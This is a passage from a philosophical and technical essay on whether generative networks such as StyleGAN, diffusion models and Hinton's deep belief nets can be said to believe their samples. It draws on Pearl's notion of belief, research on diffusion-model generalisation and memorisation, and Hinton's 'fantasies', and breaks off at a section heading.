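# Whether generative neural networks believe the samples they produce

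## How generative networks work and what the word belief can mean

A generative neural network is a program that learns from a large collection of examples, such as photographs or sentences, and then produces new items of the same kind. In February 2019 the software engineer Phillip Wang put one online under the name This Person Does Not Exist. PetaPixel's *This Website Generates AI Portraits of People Who Don’t Exist* (2019) reported that the site shows a single face and that reloading the page brings up another. The faces come from StyleGAN, a network that researchers at the chip maker Nvidia had built. A reporter for CNN Business described one of these nonexistent people as a little girl with rosy cheeks, blue-gray eyes, wispy red hair and the beginnings of a smile.

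Most people would say that StyleGAN believes nothing about her, since it only does arithmetic. But some of the people who built such networks have talked as if the networks do have beliefs. In their lecture course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues tell students that by drawing examples from a network "we can see what kinds of data the network believes in". Geoffrey Hinton is a central figure in the field, and some of his networks have "belief" in their name. Whether this is more than a figure of speech depends on how the networks produce samples and on which of several meanings of "belief" is intended.

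### A table with three words

A probability distribution is a list of possible outcomes with a share of probability for each, the shares adding up to 1. A generative model is a system that has learned a distribution from data and can draw new items from it. Suppose a language model has received the words "The cat sat on the" and gives these probabilities for the next word. (The numbers are invented, and a real model's table has many thousands of rows.)

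| Next word | Probability | At temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| sofa | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| moon | 0.10 | 0.02 |

To pick a word, the computer generates a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.6 gives "mat", one from 0.6 to 0.9 gives "sofa", and one above 0.9 gives "moon". If the number is 0.72, the word is "sofa". That word is a sample, meaning one item drawn from the model.

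The likelihood of an item is the probability that the model assigns to it, which is 0.3 for "sofa". For a longer text, the probabilities at each step are multiplied, so if the model then gives "and" a probability of 0.2, the likelihood of "sofa and" is 0.06. Brightness in images varies continuously, so no exact image has a probability above zero, and the likelihood is a probability density instead. A density can be larger than 1, which puzzled a student in a lecture that Isola (2024) gave at MIT. It gives a probability only when added up over a range of images.

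The last column of the table shows the effect of lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often sampling picks less probable words. Neal (1992), in *Connectionist learning of belief networks*, gives the rule for an older type of network, which is to raise every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescale so that the total is 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the three entries become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the last column. The random number 0.72 now lands on "mat". As T approaches zero, the probability of "mat" approaches 1, and when T is above 1, the probabilities become more equal.

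The network is the same in both columns, but the sampling propensity of "sofa", meaning how often it would come up over many draws, falls from 30% to 20%. Anyone who wants to infer a network's beliefs from its samples has to decide which column to use.

The probabilities come from training, most often by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the network's weights to make the examples in the data as probable as possible. Isola describes this as pushing the curve up where the data lie. Total probability has to stay at 1, so the curve sinks elsewhere. The objective contains no term for truth, so true sentences gain probability to the extent that they, or sentences like them, are in the data.

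Many generative models also have latent variables, internal quantities outside the data that the model uses to generate or explain it. Isola had his students make such a model with a coin, drawing a river that turned left on heads and right on tails. They flipped heads, heads, heads, tails. The drawing was the sample, the four flips were the latent variables, and that river had a probability of 1 in 16. *Generative neural networks*, a chapter of Cambridge lecture notes, expresses the same idea as a formula, X = f(Z), where Z is random, f is the network and X is the picture. People often call Z "noise". Isola dislikes the term because these numbers fix everything that the instruction leaves open. If the instruction is "a bird", they determine its colour, its size and the angle of view.

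### Five ways of generating

A Boltzmann machine consists of units that are either on or off, with symmetric connections between them. Leaving out a bias term for each unit, the "energy" of a pattern is minus the sum of the weights on connections between units that are both on. The probability of a pattern is proportional to exp(−energy). With two units and a weight of 2 between them, the pattern "both on" has energy −2 and the other three patterns have energy 0, so "both on" has probability e²/(e² + 3), or about 71%. To generate a sample, the program starts from an arbitrary pattern and visits the units repeatedly, setting each one on or off at random with odds that depend on the others. Eventually the states of the visible units form a sample, though Neal admits that it is hard to say how long to wait. A deep belief net has several layers of such units. The top two layers have symmetric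 connections and act as an associative memory, and one-way connections run down from them (Hinton, 2009, *Deep belief networks*). The top two layers settle into a pattern, and a single downward pass then produces the image.

A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder maps each training image to a small cloud of latent values, and the decoder maps latent values back to an image. Training rewards good reconstructions and keeps the clouds close to one simple bell-shaped distribution. To generate a new image, the program draws latent values from that distribution and runs only the decoder on them. The exact likelihood of an image would be a sum over all the latent settings that could have led to it, p(x) = Σ p(x | z) p(z). This sum takes too much computation, so training raises a lower bound on the likelihood instead.

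StyleGAN belongs to a third family, generative adversarial networks, or GANs. The generator takes a list of random numbers and computes an image in one pass. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the training program adjusts the generator's weights to make the discriminator do worse. GANs don't compute a likelihood, and Isola remarks that methods which produce samples but no density are hard to evaluate because of this. StyleGAN therefore doesn't compute how probable the image of the red-haired girl was.

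Diffusion models work by removing noise. The training program adds varying amounts of random noise to real images and adjusts a network until it can estimate the noise in each noisy image. To generate an image, one starts with pure noise and repeatedly uses the network to remove some of it. *Generative Modeling* (Zhu and Isola, 2025) gives a general description of step-by-step sampling that also applies here, in which a random starting point moves gradually towards regions of higher probability. For images, these are the regions where pictures like the training images lie.

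An autoregressive language model writes from left to right. The network takes in the text so far and outputs a table like the one above, with a row for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. One entry is added to the end of the text, and the network takes in the longer text to produce the next table. According to Zhu and Isola, large language models mostly work this way. The likelihood of a whole text is easy to compute because it is the product of the probabilities at each step. A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. Chat assistants are made by post-training, a later stage that uses example dialogues, people's preferences or rewards.

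Chance enters these systems at different points. In a GAN, it enters at the start and the rest is fixed computation, so the same random numbers give the same image. In a Boltzmann machine, every unit makes its own random draw. In a language model, the network outputs probabilities, and a random-number generator outside the network then picks the word. Isola distinguishes more generally between a network that outputs samples and one that outputs a distribution, which "another algorithm" then samples from. In *A Tutorial on Helmholtz Machines*, a guide to a relative of the deep belief net, Kirby (2006) writes the draw as a separate function, SAMPLE, that takes a probability p and returns 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise.

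In the cat example, the network gave "mat" a much higher probability than "sofa", but "sofa" was chosen by a random-number generator that holds no information about cats or furniture. If the model believes something here, the table of probabilities seems to be better evidence of it than the chosen word. Even so, 0.3 is the probability that a certain word comes next, and treating it as an opinion about where a cat sat requires a further argument.

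### Three uses of "belief"

In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl wanted machines to reason from uncertain evidence, as a doctor does from symptoms. His paper *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (1986) defines a belief network as a graph whose nodes are variables or propositions (statements that can be true or false, such as "input 1 has failed"). Arrows show which nodes directly influence which, and conditional probabilities give the strength of the influence. Pearl used "belief network" and "Bayesian network" interchangeably, and he chose the two names to stress that the numbers are probabilities and come from somebody's judgment.

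Pearl (1987), in *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs*, defines belief as BEL(x) = P(x | e), the probability that a variable has the value x given all the evidence e received so far. His example is a circuit with three inputs, whose output is on only if all the inputs are on. Pearl uses symbols rather than numbers, but if each input has an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, the belief that input 1 has failed starts at 0.1. If the output then goes off and a check shows that input 2 is working, that belief rises to 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.53. Belief in this sense is only a conditional probability. The usage is still current, and Ghahramani and Rasmussen, in *Graphical Models*, use "belief propagation" for a method of computing such probabilities.

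Philosophers usually use "belief" to mean an attitude. To believe that there is cereal in the cupboard is to take that to be true and be ready to reason and act on it. Philosophers disagree about what this consists in: an inner representation with a certain role, a set of dispositions, or whatever attitude best makes sense of the believer's behaviour. In Pearl's example, John goes to the cupboard for cereal, finds it empty and concludes that Mary finished the box at breakfast. He goes without hesitating or consulting a probability, and when he finds evidence against his belief, he replaces it with another firm belief. Pearl wrote his 1987 paper because his earlier networks, whose probabilities shift smoothly with each piece of evidence, did not capture this behaviour.

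The third use is credence, a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. A person with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain more likely than not and, on the usual account, would bet accordingly. Credence and BEL are both written as probabilities, and Pearl intended his networks as a model of human inference. But a credence is a state of a believer, whereas BEL has a value in any graph that someone has filled in with probabilities, even if nothing there is a believer.

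Pearl describes the lottery paradox, the standard objection to the view that believing something is just having a high enough credence in it. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If 99% credence is enough for belief, a person should believe of every ticket that it will lose, while knowing that one of them will win.

Pearl proposed accepting the most probable complete account of the evidence, but he also gave an example of how this goes wrong. A medical test gives a man an 80% chance of being healthy. He imagines ten equally likely things he might do if he is healthy, such as taking a trip to the Bahamas. Each healthy future now has a probability of 8%, while illness still has 20%, so the most probable account is that he is ill. Pearl's answer is that someone has to decide beforehand which distinctions matter, on practical grounds.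 If so, knowing the probability someone assigns to every proposition isn't enough to determine what they believe outright. Inferring beliefs from a generative network is harder still, because its probabilities are mostly for words or pixels rather than propositions.

### How the word got into "deep belief net"

The word "belief" came into neural networks through Radford Neal at the University of Toronto. He made a network that could learn what a Boltzmann machine learns, but faster, by replacing the symmetric connections with one-way connections. Neal (1990) presented the result in *Learning Stochastic Feedforward Networks*. The title of the 1992 journal version included "belief networks" because the new networks "turn out to fall within" the class that Pearl had studied. That classification is mathematically correct. Neal also pointed out that the units in his networks need not stand for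 anything people would recognise, unlike those in an expert system, which each stand for a proposition that means something to the expert.

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) built a deeper network of this kind in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* and kept the word "belief" in its name. The naming never depended on whether a network takes anything to be true. If the 1990 title had stuck, the same network might now be called a deep stochastic feedforward net, and fewer people would wonder what it believes.

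Pearl's definition still applies to a small belief net. In an example from slides by Hinton and colleagues, a house may jump because a truck hits it or because of an earthquake. The weights give each cause a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and either cause alone gives the house an even chance of jumping. Once someone observes the house jump, the belief that a truck hit it rises to about one half. Before any observation, that belief is 1 in 22,000, which is also how often a truck appears when the network generates freely. So the long-run frequency of trucks in the samples matches a belief in Pearl's sense. But BEL for the truck stays at 1 in 22,000 even while the network is generating a scene in which a truck hits the house. StyleGAN has no node for the proposition that the red-haired girl exists, so there is not even a BEL value for her.

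## How a network produces samples that were not in its data

A generative network is trained to fit a finite set of examples, and the best possible fit is to reproduce only those examples. For diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step, this follows from a short calculation. It is therefore puzzling that these models produce faces that match no photograph in their data.

### Why perfect training would give only copies

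Call a clean training image x, the strength of the added noise σ, and the resulting noisy image y. Estimating the noise in y amounts to recovering x, since subtracting the noise leaves the image. The penalty is the squared error. Several clean images could have led to the same y, and the guess with the lowest expected penalty is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given y. If the training set consists of n images x₁ to xₙ, those are the only candidates, so the ideal denoiser is

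D(y) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

Here ‖y − xᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between pixels. The weights add up to 1, and training images closer to y get more weight.

Suppose each image is a single pixel and the training set has one black image (0) and one white image (1). The noisy value is 0.6. When σ is 1, white has a weight of 0.52, so the denoiser returns a medium grey. When σ is 0.2, white's weight is 0.92, and when σ is 0.1, it is above 0.9999. In a real run, the noisy value also moves towards white at every step, which increases white's weight further, and the run ends on exactly white, a training image.

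*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes this as a feedback loop between the weights and the image. It calls the weights a "posterior belief distribution", which is correct in Pearl's sense of belief, because each weight is the probability, given the noisy image, that a particular training image was its source. But when the program generates a picture, it starts from pure noise with no source image, so the claim that a training image was the source is false for every training image, including the one whose weight ends up close to 1.

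Kamb and Ganguli conclude that a diffusion model produces original samples only because it fails to reach its training objective. That can't be the whole explanation, since most ways of failing would produce smudged images.

### A beard without a hat

A very small model can show how a failure can be systematic. Suppose the training data are three faces, one with a hat and a beard, one with only a hat, and one with neither. The model stores two numbers, the share of faces with hats (2/3) and the share with beards (1/3), and treats the two features as independent. It therefore produces a face with a beard and no hat in one sample out of nine on average, although the data contain no such face.

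| Face | Share of training data | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hat and beard | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Hat only | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| Beard only | 0 | 1/9 |
| Neither | 1/3 | 2/9 |

One sample in nine has a beard and no hat, a combination that never occurred in the data. As a result, the model fits the data worse than a model that had stored the three training faces. It gives those faces a joint likelihood of 2/9 × 4/9 × 2/9, or about 0.022, compared with 1/27, or about 0.037, for the model that stored them. More training won't close the gap, because the model has no way to represent that the beard came with a hat.

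*Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) proves something similar for diffusion models with a linear denoiser, which computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of the input pixels. Such a denoiser retains only the average image and how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Levine and Weiss built two data sets that share these statistics, one with three clusters of points and the other with two. In theory, a linear denoiser trained on either one generates the same distribution.

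### Two networks that produce the same face

Real networks are far more flexible than this. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) tests how much a network's samples depend on the particular images in its training set. The researchers trained pairs of networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The two networks in a pair had the same design, with 7.6 million weights, but were trained on non-overlapping sets of N photographs, with N between 1 and 100,000. The researchers then ran both networks from the same random noise.

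When trained on up to 100 photographs, each network returned near-copies of them. At 1,000, the outputs still resembled a training photograph but had distorted regions. At 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which did not resemble the photographs in either set.

That face can't be a copy of one training photograph, since the networks had none in common. Their photographs did come from the same population of faces, and the networks had the same design. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trace part of the agreement to the population, because two large samples of faces have nearly the same averages and correlations between pixels. The agreement doesn't show that the networks represent faces accurately, since they could share an error, just as two thermometers from the same factory can both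 read two degrees high. Kadkhodaie and colleagues accept this, and define generalisation as independence from the particular training images, whatever the remaining error.

The result also depends on reusing the noise. In this experiment the sampling program starts from noise and then adds a little more at every step. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, reran the published networks to find out whether the starting noise or the added noise matters. They compared images by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical images and around 0 for unrelated ones. The starting noise made little difference, but the average similarity was 0.91 when two runs shared the added noise and 0.02 when they did not.

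Different noise should produce different faces, so this result doesn't contradict the original finding. But in a second experiment, Emmerling and colleagues trained two networks on only 500 butterfly pictures each, and these also produced similar images when given the same noise. High similarity between two networks is therefore weaker evidence that they learned from a large population than it first appeared.

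### New pictures from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli studied how network design contributes to new samples in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in an image. This imposes two restrictions. Each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it (locality), and the network processes a pattern the same way wherever it appears (translation symmetry). They derived the best denoiser that satisfies both restrictions.

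The formula has the same form, but its weights now come from comparing patches with patches, separately at each pixel. Around one pixel the weights may concentrate on a piece of training face 12, and around a distant pixel on a piece of face 40. The picture is new because the weights favor different training faces in different places. If they were beliefs about where the whole picture came from, they would contradict each other.

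Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. The ideal denoiser can only reproduce these two. With patches of 3 × 3 pixels and edges that wrap around, the restricted denoiser can produce any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, as do many patterns of blobs and bands. The number of such images grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

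They also tested the theory on trained networks, giving both the same starting noise and comparing the results image by image. On four standard sets of small images, the median r² was about 0.9 or higher, where 1 would be a perfect match. They had to measure in the networks how the patch size shrinks during a run, but they fitted nothing else. A theory with two restrictions and a list of training patches can therefore predict most of what these networks draw, including mistakes such as the three-legged trousers that networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes produce. The extra legs appear because the patches are less than about five pixels wide late in a run, so whether a leg forms at one place doesn't depend on how many are forming elsewhere.

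Many image generators also use attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. For one such network the median r² fell to 0.77, which is well above the ideal denoiser's 0.48 but leaves a good deal unexplained. Kamb and Ganguli observe that attention often seems to form a coherent object from the patchwork.

*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) gives a more general account of why restrictions lead to new images. In its simplified model, noise or a narrower view of the image makes it harder to infer which training item was the source. Once the uncertainty is large enough, the model stops copying.

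Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to architecture. According to Levine and Weiss, Lukoianov and colleagues attribute the novelty to the statistics of the data instead. Levine and Weiss trained versions of one network with different numbers of pooling layers on the same 1,000 CelebA faces, and used the same noise for each. Pooling layers shrink the image inside the network, so each output pixel depends on a larger area. With four pooling layers, the network mostly returned training photographs. With three, the usual setting, it produced new and fairly realistic faces, and with two, the faces were badly distorted.

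Since the data never changed, data statistics alone can't explain the differences. Locality can't either, because some variants with equally wide views also produced very different pictures. Levine and Weiss argue that new samples look right only when the architecture's restrictions happen to suit the data. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far, and it answers the worry about smudges. The network doesn't fit its examples exactly, but the way it departs from them matches some of the regularities of faces.

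### When networks copy

A network with enough capacity could still store its training set if trained for long enough. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long that takes. They trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale CelebA faces, and counted a sample as memorised if its distance to the nearest training face was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

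The networks with 4 million weights produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the data set. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps per training image, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and 3 million for 10,000. A larger data set therefore gives a longer period in which the network produces good faces without copying training images. The delay grew with the size of the data set even when the researchers used every image at every step, so it occurs not only because each image in a larger set comes up less often.

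Their explanation is that the ideal denoiser has a smooth part, close to what an unlimited supply of faces would give, and a jagged part specific to the training images. Networks learn smooth functions first. This may also explain the butterfly experiment. Fifty passes through 500 pictures is at most 25,000 updates, which could be too few for copying to start. However, the two set-ups differ in several ways, and Bonnaire and colleagues mostly used a slower training method than usual.

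*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports trouble finding any set-up on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, that gave decent images and also eventually copied the training images within a practical amount of training. It conjectures that most real data sets are so large that training stops long before copying would begin. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that larger networks kept copying up to larger data sets. It also reports that "spurious patterns" briefly appear around the point where copying gives way to new images. In an associative memory, these are stable states that match no stored item.

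But large commercial systems do copy some images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and generated 500 pictures from each. They flagged a possible copy when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, since different noise should give different pictures. Among the 175 million pictures, a strict distance measure confirmed 94 copied images, and inspection by eye found a few more. One was a portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, which the model reproduced almost pixel for pixel when prompted with her name.

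Most of the copied images occurred at least 100 times in the training data, though the search targeted duplicates and so exaggerates their role. Repetition isn't necessary, since Imagen, a larger Google model, reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images in its data, each of which occurred only once. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, obtained largely intact training images even from systems whose makers had removed duplicates.

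Nasr and colleagues also trained 16 smaller models on random halves of CIFAR-10, sampled about a million images and found copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the dataset. These models take no text prompt, so the researchers couldn't look for copies by repeatedly entering a caption. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the count depended on being able to search the training set. Someone who sees only one image from such a model can't tell whether it is a copy.

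### Are the built-in assumptions beliefs?

The copied portrait of Lotz looks like memory, but copying is poor evidence of belief because a person can remember a picture without having a view on whether it shows anything true.

When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable picture of him that they did not count as a copy, because it was not close to any single training photograph. The weights evidently contain information about his appearance that isn't tied to one image. That information came from the training data, and different photographs would have changed it. So a new image reflects regularities the network has learned as well as its built-in assumptions.

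It is harder to say whether a model's assumptions are beliefs. The hat-and-beard model treats hats and beards as independent, which could be called a belief, but it cannot represent the alternative. If it were trained on a million bearded men in hats and a million hatless women, it would still produce hatless men with beards. No training data could change this, because the independence is built into the model.

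Kadkhodaie and colleagues ran tests of this kind on real networks. They trained one on 100,000 images of plain disks that varied only in horizontal position, vertical position, size, disk brightness, and background brightness. At low noise, the best denoiser would preserve these five kinds of variation and remove everything else. The network learned to preserve all five, but it also preserved wavy patterns along the edge of the disk and across the background, which are useful for denoising photographs but not disks.

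In another test, the researchers scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way. A single fixed rule would undo the scrambling, so no information was lost, yet the network performed substantially worse. It relied on neighbouring pixels being related, even when this was not true of any image in its training data.

*On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) finds more evidence of the preference for wavy patterns in convolutional networks, but apparently not in transformers, the attention-based design that language models also use. An engineer can remove the assumption by choosing another architecture, without giving the network any evidence against it, so it looks like a habit built into the network's design. Human vision has similar habits. It tends to interpret shading as if light came from above, even when the viewer knows that the lamp is on the floor, and it would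 be odd to say that this viewer believes the light is overhead.

One of Kamb and Ganguli's results fits this verdict less well. They compared two convolutional designs, a ResNet and a UNet. Each output pixel in the ResNet depends on an area of at most 17 × 17 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, so the network can't use the edges to locate pixels near the centre. The UNet can use the whole image, but on three data sets it still treated patterns the same way wherever they appeared, except near the edges. On CelebA, where eyes and mouths are nearly always in the same places, it learned to use absolute position and produced better-structured faces than the ResNet did.

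For the UNet, translation symmetry was a default that training preserved on some data and removed on others, much as a person might start with an expectation and revise it. This default is a better candidate for belief than the ResNet's fixed restriction because it responds to evidence. But it concerns where patterns tend to occur on a grid of pixels. Whether a new face expresses any proposition about people is a separate question.

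### Invention and error

If the beard in the hat-and-beard example is replaced with the shadow of a hat brim across the forehead, the training faces show a hat with a shadow, a hat without one on a dull day, or neither. The numbers stay the same, so one sample in nine has the shadow but no hat. Unlike a beard without a hat, a shadow with nothing to cast it is impossible. The model produces both by the same multiplication, and its two numbers don't indicate which is possible.

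Rathkopf (2026) argues in *From Hallucination to Reliability* that errors are unavoidable in any model that produces complex new items. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and no data set could show which regions of such a space are realistic, so a model that goes beyond its examples will sometimes be wrong. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, has produced detailed structures where none exist.

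Rathkopf uses the word "hallucination" only for errors that a model introduces through its own generative activity. A model can also be wrong because it faithfully reproduces a mislabelled example. Language models can make both kinds of error, and they also have sources of error unique to them.

A program might be able to detect hallucinations by monitoring the model as it generates a sample. Rathkopf describes an attempt by Aithal and colleagues, who define a hallucination as a sample from a region where real data are very rare. They found that the model's estimate of the final image fluctuates unusually while it generates such a sample. In experiments where they knew exactly how the data had been generated, discarding the samples with the largest fluctuations removed 95% of the hallucinations.

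This internal signal is real, but it indicates distance from the data rather than falsehood. Rathkopf objects that a sample between known examples may be a discovery, which the filter would also discard. In the toy case, a filter that worked perfectly by this definition would remove both the shadow without a hat and the man with a beard and no hat, because the training data contain neither.

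## Hinton's claim that samples show what a network has in mind

Hinton's remark about what a network "believes in" goes back at least to April 2007, when he used it in his slides for *An efficient way to learn deep generative models*. He explains there that generating an example from a belief net is easy, but inferring the hidden causes of an example is hard. He makes the remark to explain why sampling is convenient, and does not argue there that "believes" is the right word. He kept the sentence in his *UCL Tutorial on: Deep Belief Nets* and later in his lecture course.

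In the same slides, Hinton also calls the samples fantasies. On one slide he asks what goes on "in its mind" if we show the network random pixels and ask it "to fantasize from there". People don't usually believe their fantasies, so this description fits poorly with the idea that the network believes its samples.

The closest thing to an argument for this claim is in the 2006 paper on deep belief nets, in a short section headed "Looking into the mind of a neural network". The section follows an experiment with handwritten digits, and the argument is hard to assess without knowing what the network did.

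### The digit network

Hinton and colleagues built a network whose lowest layer has 784 units, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image. Above it are two layers of 500 units and a top layer of 2,000. The top layer is also connected to ten label units, one for each digit from 0 to 9. That makes about 1.7 million connections (784 × 500 + 500 × 500 + 510 × 2,000).

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The researchers first trained the layers one at a time, from the bottom up, on 44,000 of the training images. At that stage the network misclassified 2.49% of the test images. They then adjusted all the layers together for 300 passes through the data, which reduced the error to 1.39%. Another 59 passes, using all 60,000 training images, reduced it to 1.25%. Training took about a week. The best competing method that,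 like this network, used no knowledge of image geometry had an error rate of 1.4%.

To read a digit, the program puts the image on the pixel units and works upwards to the second layer of 500. It then tries each of the ten labels with the resulting pattern and picks the label that makes the combination most probable.

Generating a digit works in the opposite direction, from label to image. To generate a 2, the researchers clamp the label by holding the unit for "2" on and the other nine off. The program then sets each of the 2,000 top units on or off at random, with odds that depend on the label and on the 500 units below. Next it resets those 500 units, with odds that depend on the 2,000. These two steps make one round of Gibbs sampling, and the program ran 1,000 rounds between samples. After the last round, it makes a single pass down through the lower layers to the pixels to produce an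 image of a 2.

According to *Explanation of the digit movies*, which accompanies animations of the process, 300 rounds from a random start are not quite enough to reach a state that suits the label every time. In another demonstration, Hinton and colleagues started the network from an image of random pixels and made a downward pass every 20 rounds. Each pass produced a picture of what was happening in the top layers without affecting them.

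When the researchers clamp the label to 2, they choose the digit themselves. The sample is then evidence of what the network has learned twos look like, but not that it has concluded from any image it was given that a 2 is present.

### How training treats the network's own fantasies

The rule that trains each layer comes from Boltzmann machines. As Hinton explains in *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?*, it has two phases. In the positive phase, the program fixes a training example on the visible units, lets the hidden units respond, and records how often each connected pair of units is on together. In the negative phase, it lets the whole network run freely and records the same thing. Each weight then changes by

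Δw = ε (⟨s₁s₂⟩data − ⟨s₁s₂⟩free)

where the angle brackets stand for how often the two units are on together and ε is a small step size.

The Boltzmann machine described earlier, with two units and a weight of 2, has both units on about 71% of the time when it runs freely. Suppose that in the data both are on only 50% of the time, and that the other three patterns are equally common. The difference is 0.50 − 0.71 = −0.21, so the weight falls. It stops falling at about 1.1, where e^w/(e^w + 3) is one half and the two frequencies are equal.

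In a large network the free-running phase takes far too long. Hinton's shortcut, contrastive divergence, starts at a training image and runs for only a few steps. In a network with a single layer of hidden units, the image turns some of them on, these generate a new version of the image, and the new version sets the hidden units again. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Nonlinear Structure Using Contrastive Backpropagation*, Hinton, Osindero and colleagues (2006) use a related procedure and call its product a "confabulation", psychologists' word for false memories produced without intent to deceive. Training lowers the energy of the real image and raises the energy of the confabulation. Lower energy means higher probability, and they describe energy as a measure of how "surprised" the network is.

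Hinton's slides jokingly caption the training image "reality" and its reconstruction "better than reality". The joke makes sense because, if the weights are imperfect, a few steps of free running move the image away from the data and towards something the network currently makes more probable. The rule then corrects the weights to reduce this bias.

Training consists largely of making the network's fantasies less probable, but it removes only their excess over the data. In the two-unit machine, once the weight has settled at 1.1, "both on" is still the most common pattern when the machine runs freely, and it comes up exactly as often as in the data. A well-trained network's fantasies are what is left after many comparisons with real examples. If anything, this counts for rather than against the idea that the network believes them, because we expect beliefs to give way when they conflict with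 the evidence.

Training does not always make fantasies less probable. Hinton (2006), in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*, describes an older method with a "sleep" phase, in which the network "produces fantasies from its generative model". The hidden units that produced each fantasy are known, so the upward connections can be trained to recover them from the image. This phase leaves the downward connections unchanged, so the fantasy remains as probable as before. The digit network used a variant of this method for its lower layers and the contrastive rule for its top two.

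I think the more serious difficulty is that, in the Boltzmann machine, only the training program distinguishes data from fantasy. It adds the frequencies from one phase and subtracts those from the other. The hidden units follow the same update rule in both phases, and the same pattern of on and off units can occur in both. But when a person has a fantasy without believing it, the difference is somewhere in that person's mind.

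### From "in mind" to "believes in"

Hinton and colleagues describe the downward passes as a way to see what the top layers have "in mind", and they add that the word is "not intended to be metaphorical". They define a mental state as the state of a hypothetical outside world, namely the world in which the network's internal representation would be accurate perception. The picture shows that hypothetical world. Combined with the remark on the slides, this gives an argument:

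1. What an internal state represents is the outside world that would make it an accurate perception.
2. The downward pass displays that world.
3. So the sample displays what the state represents.
4. So the network believes in what the sample shows.

The 2006 paper supports the argument as far as line 3. Only the slides talk of believing.

One advantage of the definition in line 1 is that it allows a representation to be wrong. Hinton's slides include a small network with 50 hidden units that had seen only 2s. Given some other digit, it "tries to see every image as a 2", and its reconstruction looks like a 2. On Hinton's definition, the network's state represents a 2, because a 2 would have made it accurate. If a state instead represented whatever had caused it, this one would represent the other digit and there would be no mistake. The definition also doesn't require inner pictures. Someone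 who sees stars after a bump on the head can say what would have to be out there for their eyes to be working properly, without anything in their head being star-shaped.

This risks circularity, however, because to know whether a state is accurate, we already have to know what it represents. The natural fix is to say that a state represents whatever would normally produce it in perception. For the digit network, that is an array of pixels with strokes arranged like a 2. Ink on paper, chalk on a blackboard, or a program that writes the values directly could all produce such an array. The network receives 784 numbers in each case, so its "external world" hardly extends beyond the pixels.

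Line 2 is only roughly true. After the joint training, the digit network has separate connections for going up and going down, so an image produced on the way down may not bring back the same pattern on the way up. Training pushes the two directions towards agreement, but Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that the upward inference is only approximate. The units in the lower layers also switch on at random, so a single state of the top layers can lead to many different images, and we see a typical one.

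These are matters of degree, and line 3 seems about right for the digit network, but it doesn't apply to every generative network. StyleGAN's generator takes in random numbers and never an image, so perceiving a scene could not have put it into the state from which it generated the red-haired girl. On Hinton's definition, that state represents nothing. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that takes in images, so the definition can apply to it. A language model processes and generates text with the same network, and the sentence "The cat sat on the sofa" leads to the same internal state whether a person typed it or the model sampled it. But text would normally produce that state, and the text can exist even if no cat sat on a sofa.

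The step to line 4 is different in kind, and better engineering would not help it. A woman who hears a noise at night and pictures a burglar in her kitchen represents a burglar there. If there were one and she were looking at him, a similar state would be accurate perception. But she may or may not believe that he is there, and this affects whether she calls the police. A state's content determines the conditions under which it would be accurate, but not whether anyone believes that those conditions hold.

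A defender of Hinton could answer that the burglar is only imagined, whereas the digit network generates samples with the same layers it uses for seeing. Perhaps a state of the perceptual system, unlike a daydream, includes belief. We can check this against people whose visual systems produce vivid scenes that they don't believe.

### Charles Bonnet syndrome

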